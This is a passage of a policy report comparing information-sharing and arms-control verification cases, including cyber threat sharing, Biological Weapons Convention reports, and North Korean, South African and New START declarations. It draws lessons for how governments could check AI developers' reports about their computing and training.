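A company attacked by hackers often learns things that would help others defend themselves, such as the address of the attackers' server or a digital fingerprint of their software. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to get American companies to share this information. It protects them from lawsuits over sharing it in the approved way, exempts what they share with the government from public records requests, and limits how regulators can use it. The Department of Homeland Security runs a free system that passes this information automatically between the government and private organisations.

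Recipients can check an indicator fairly easily by looking for it in their own networks, and a company has little reason to invent one. Getting companies to contribute has been harder. The department's inspector general found in 2020 that many organisations had joined the system to receive indicators but few were sharing any. In 2024 the inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by more than 90 percent between 2020 and 2022, partly because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

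Protection from lawsuits makes sharing less risky for a company but doesn't give it much to gain. Sharing still takes staff time, and if that time is worth more to the company than the goodwill it earns, the company loses by sharing even without the legal risks. Most of the benefit goes to other organisations, which can receive indicators whether or not they contribute.

These figures can't show whether the law failed, because nobody knows how much companies would have shared without it. Many companies also exchange warnings through private industry groups, which the law protects but the department's system doesn't count. A fall in volume isn't always a loss, since a thousand indicators that defenders can act on may be worth more than a million old addresses. Losing one big contributor can also change the total without changing how most companies behave. Counts of incident reports from six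 AI developers would be hard to interpret for the same reasons.

Companies have also had reason to doubt that the protection would last. Congress passed the law for a ten-year term, let it lapse on 30 September 2025, and revived it that November only until the end of January 2026. A developer deciding whether to build a system for sharing information about attacks on its models would want to know that the protection will still exist when the system is ready.

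### The cases side by side

| Case | What participants reported | Who could check it | Penalty for lying | Protection for candour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department registry | Cuts in greenhouse gases | Anyone with the utilities' fuel records | Criminal law on false statements, but nothing for selective ones | None | Utilities reported cuts while their emissions rose |
| Responsible Care | Progress on management practices, to a trade association | No outsider at first | Expulsion, which the association hadn't used | None in law | No evidence that members improved faster |
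| Toxics Release Inventory (compulsory) | Releases of toxic chemicals | The EPA, partly, through air monitors | Fines | None | Some reported drops didn't appear in the air |
| Audit Policy | Violations of environmental law | EPA inspectors, though screening was weak | Loss of leniency, and criminal law | Reduced or waived penalties | Fewer reported releases, mainly at sites with clean records |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Mistakes and near misses | NASA's analysts and other witnesses | Criminal law | Removal of names and limited immunity | Useful for finding hazards but not for measuring rates |
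| Cyber threat sharing | Technical signs of attacks | Recipients, in their own networks | Criminal law | Protection from lawsuits and public records requests | Few contributors and a steep fall in volume |

The evidence doesn't show that combining the best entry from each column would work for AI. The cases differ in several columns at once, so an official can't tell whether pilots are candid because of the immunity, because NASA receives the reports, or because other people saw what happened. The researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random, but nobody did that with any of these protections.

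In the registry and toxic-release studies, researchers could identify misleading reports because someone else had kept records of the fuel or the air for another purpose, using a method the companies couldn't choose. Governments that want to check AI developers' reports in the same way need to arrange for such records before developers start reporting. For compute, they could ask cloud providers and power companies now to keep their invoices and meter readings for several years, even if nobody yet plans to examine them.

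Officials could also run a small experiment within a single company, since there are too few developers to learn much from comparing companies under different rules. They might randomly divide a developer's data centres into two groups and announce that an auditor will check every job log from the first group and perhaps a few from the second. If the auditor then found more errors in the second group's logs, officials would know that the prospect of checking affected what the developer wrote, and roughly how much.

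## What do states' declarations to one another teach?

What states tell one another about their weapons also depends on whether they expect to be checked. Arms control is a useful comparison for AI because the declaring state has secrets to guard and the receiving state suspects it of hiding something. Omissions usually matter more than errors, since one undeclared factory can be more dangerous than any miscount at the declared ones.

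The declarations also differ in how strongly states are obliged to make them. A treaty requires some of them. Others are politically binding, meaning that states agreed at a conference to make them but took on no legal duty.

| Declaration | Status | How others could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly reports on biology, since 1987 | Politically binding | No inspections |
| South Africa's nuclear material, 1991 | Required by treaty | Records, measurements and visits |
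| North Korea's nuclear material, 1992 | Required by treaty | Samples and visits |
| South Africa's former weapons programme, 1993 | Largely voluntary | Records, interviews and visits |
| American and Russian strategic arms, 2011–2023 | Required by treaty | Inspections and satellites |

### Biological weapons: reports that nobody inspects

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Its members instead agreed to submit yearly reports on subjects including high-security laboratories, biodefence research, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. The public can read a state's report only if that state consents, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions*.

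For most of the scheme's history, fewer than half of the members reported in any given year. In *BWC confidence-building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues also point to doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate, and to how little anyone analyses them. Higher participation wouldn't remove those doubts, because a country with a secret programme has a good reason to send a report that looks in order. A small country may send nothing simply because no official has time to fill in the forms.

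The Soviet Union did roughly that in the late 1980s, when it sent reports while running a huge biological weapons programme, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from a Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, not from comparing the reports. In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme, and Russia admitted in its report that year that offensive work had continued up to March 1992. Defectors have described much more than Russia disclosed in that report, and the US government has complained for years that Russia's reports don't show whether it destroyed everything.

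States still disagree about whether voluntary openness helps. Some see it as a distraction from formal verification, while others want to use it to test ideas for verification, according to CBW Events, which follows the Convention's meetings. A working group of the members has a mandate to consider both transparency and verification, including legally binding measures, according to a document from UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. AI companies' voluntary reports could also serve as a trial for verification, provided that officials test them, unlike the biological reports, which have mostly gone untested for almost four decades.

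### North Korea: plutonium that recorded its own history

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, and in May 1992 it gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) the required initial report on its nuclear material. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), North Korean officials told inspectors they had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990.

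The inspectors wiped the insides of the glove boxes in which technicians had handled freshly purified plutonium. One form of the metal, plutonium-241, slowly turns into americium-241, and half of it does so in about 14.3 years. Purification removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the separation took place:

years since separation ≈ 14.3 × log₂(1 + americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241),

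where the division compares numbers of atoms. After one year there are about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, after two years about 10, and after three about 16. Plutonium from a single operation should all be the same age, but the IAEA's samples suggested separate operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

Another check compared the declared plutonium with the waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of its plutonium that is plutonium-240. If the plutonium and the waste came from the same rods, they should have contained the same mixture of plutonium isotopes, but they didn't. North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had got mixed in. Some American and IAEA officials thought such explanations could account for a few of the inconsistencies, but not for the measurements in the glove boxes.

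The chemistry showed that the declaration was almost certainly false, but not how much plutonium it omitted. The undeclared plutonium amounted to a few tens of grams at most if it came from a small research reactor, but could have been several kilograms if it came from the larger one. Estimates based on intelligence reports ranged from 6 to 13 kilograms, though Albright warned that such figures might be too high because no analyst wanted to be caught underestimating.

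The inspectors needed samples of hidden waste to settle the question. North Korea had issued a standing invitation to visit any site, and in September 1992 the inspectors used it to see an apparently one-storey building near the plutonium plant. They later received intelligence that included satellite photographs. Early pictures showed two storeys, and later ones showed earth pushed up around the lower storey to make a basement. When the inspectors asked to see the basement, North Korea withdrew its invitation.

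According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the site was military and that the request relied on information from a third party. The agency answered that being military didn't exempt a site. By April 1993 North Korea had announced that it was leaving the treaty, and the agency's board had found it in non-compliance. An AI developer's promise of open access likewise deserves little credit until an evaluator has asked for something the company would rather not show.

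In 1994 North Korea also spoiled some of the remaining evidence. The IAEA wanted to measure a few hundred fuel rods from chosen positions in the larger reactor, to learn whether the rods had been there since the reactor started up. North Korea quickly unloaded the reactor and offered to let the inspectors sample rods from the storage pond instead. The inspectors refused because they would no longer know where in the reactor each rod had been, which would have made the measurements meaningless.

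### South Africa: proving that nothing is missing

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before its agreement with the IAEA took effect in September 1991. It had melted down the weapons' highly enriched uranium and returned it to the civilian atomic energy corporation ten days earlier. Its initial report listed nuclear material and facilities, as the agreement required, and didn't mention the weapons.

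The IAEA's members asked it to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete. *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1992) says inspectors "found no evidence" that the declaration was incomplete. The inspectors had also visited a site in the Kalahari Desert, where they were shown an air force storage building. They found no evidence of nuclear testing there, and South Africa had in fact never tested a weapon at the site. But it had dug two shafts for that purpose, which the 1992 report does not mention. Similarly, a developer's compute ledger could account for every chip-hour and still leave out a dangerous result if nobody had asked what the models could do.

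The inspectors' main check on the uranium was a balance. Enrichment concentrates uranium-235, the kind used in bombs, but doesn't create any, so

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the leftovers.

Suppose a plant takes in 100,000 kilograms of natural uranium, of which 0.711 percent, or 711 kilograms, is uranium-235. It declares 300 kilograms of product enriched to 90 percent, which contains 270 kilograms of uranium-235. The leftovers should contain the other 441 kilograms, or about 0.44 percent of their weight. If inspectors measure 0.40 percent, about 42 kilograms are unaccounted for, more than the 25 that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. But an error of 0.04 percentage points in measuring the leftovers would produce the same gap.

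South Africa's balances showed gaps, and its plants had measured their leftovers poorly because the material was worth little. The inspectors therefore also estimated how much the main plant could have produced. They examined many thousands of operating records on electricity use, breakdowns and chemical losses. The agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many from as far back as the mid-1970s had survived.

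In March 1993 President de Klerk disclosed the weapons programme and invited the inspectors to examine it. They interviewed its staff, visited every site they asked to see, and audited the transfers of uranium between the civilian corporation and the weapons builder. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concludes that the weapons builder had returned all the weapons uranium, and that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the amount the plant could have produced matched the amount declared.

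The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by the former IAEA official Olli Heinonen, instead says the match came from adding uranium that South Africa hadn't previously reported. The agency's 1993 report doesn't support this. It attributes the smaller gap to consultations with South African staff and a closer reading of the old records.

South Africa's openness had limits. The government destroyed most of the programme's classified documents in the week before de Klerk's announcement. It had good reason to destroy weapon designs, and the inspectors recommended destroying the sensitive ones that remained, but nobody outside could confirm that the lost files contained only designs. Heinonen notes that the agency did not list South Africa among the states whose nuclear material was all in peaceful use until its statement for 2010, almost twenty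 years after the initial report.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq exposed the weakness of checking only what a state declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that IAEA inspectors had been visiting regularly. They had verified the declared material there and found it in order, but their routine work gave them little access to the other buildings on the site.

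*The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from PNNL, a US government laboratory, traces the Additional Protocol to events in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. The IAEA approved a model text of the protocol in 1997. A state that adopts it must also declare research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of certain equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit at short notice and take samples from surfaces, where a few particles may reveal undeclared enrichment.

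States choose whether to adopt the Protocol, as South Africa did in 2002, but it binds them once they have. A developer could similarly sign a contract that lets evaluators choose which data centres and records to examine. The developer would sign voluntarily, but couldn't then refuse a request because it was awkward.

### New START: counting one missile at a time

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Every missile and bomber had its own identifier, and each country regularly told the other where its missiles were and how many warheads each carried. No earlier arms control treaty had required such detail about warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* reports that Russia had to give 48 hours' notice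 before a new solid-fuelled missile left its Votkinsk factory, so American satellites could watch for it.

Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked a missile, read its identifier and counted its warheads. The hosts could keep the warheads covered, because the inspectors only needed to count them.

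Suppose a base has 50 missiles and 5 carry more warheads than declared. Ten inspections, each of one randomly chosen missile, would have a 65 percent chance of finding a violation, but only an 18 percent chance if just one missile carried extra warheads. Sampling is much better at catching large-scale cheating than a small breach, as with repeated stretches of AI training. FAS's *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* reports that by 2020 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications.

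Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) says Russia has since 2022 failed in its duty to allow them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States withheld information in return. Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits anyway.

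The Americans could no longer check that promise on the ground. Their assessment for 2024, quoted in *The Aftermath* (2026) by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), was that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. FAS notes that this judgement relied on satellites and similar means. These could rule out large-scale cheating but couldn't establish whether Russia had slightly exceeded the limit. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Six days later, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026), Russia's foreign minister said that his country would observe the old limits only as long as the United States did.

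### Is an AI company easier to check than a state?

A large data centre draws so much power that a developer would struggle to hide it, whereas North Korea could bury a waste site under a layer of soil. But an official who can see a data centre doesn't know what its chips are doing, just as the inspectors who stood in the one-storey building didn't know what was below them. A developer might also spread its work across many smaller sites.

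Software leaves few traces of its own, which favours the developer. If a developer deletes a model and every log of its training, nothing in the chips will show when the run took place, as americium would. Signed logs and digital fingerprints can substitute for such traces, but only for runs the developer chooses to record. Unlabelled logs would be about as useful to officials as the fuel rods in North Korea's pond were to inspectors, so officials should also ask the developer to keep a record of each job's time, place and order.

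A government checking a company's claims also has the advantage of courts. It can demand the company's documents, search its offices with a warrant and fine it. When North Korea refused access, by contrast, the IAEA could only report the matter to the United Nations, where the United States then struggled to win Chinese and Japanese support for sanctions. These legal powers mainly help the developer's home government. British officials dealing with an American developer are closer to the IAEA's position, but without a treaty behind them. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

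Employees probably help officials check a company more than they help states check each other. An AI researcher can resign and join a rival company, whereas the Soviet scientist who described Biopreparat to the British had to defect to do so. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly simple to set up, but say it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

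A developer's declarations about its computing would be harder to check than a state's declarations about its missiles. A missile may sit in its silo with the same warheads for years, so a declaration about it can stay accurate that long. A developer can move a training job to another data centre in minutes, and could clear a site before inspectors arrived. Counting is also harder, because inspectors can count a warhead without uncovering it, but officials may have to look at a job's code to decide whether it was safety research.

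Officials could deal with part of this by checking past activity. At the end of each day, the developer would send them a digital fingerprint of each data centre's complete job list, without revealing the list. Months later, officials would pick a site and a day at random, ask for that list, check it against the fingerprint, and compare it with the power readings for the same hours. As with the missiles, the developer would have to commit to every list before it knew which one officials would check.
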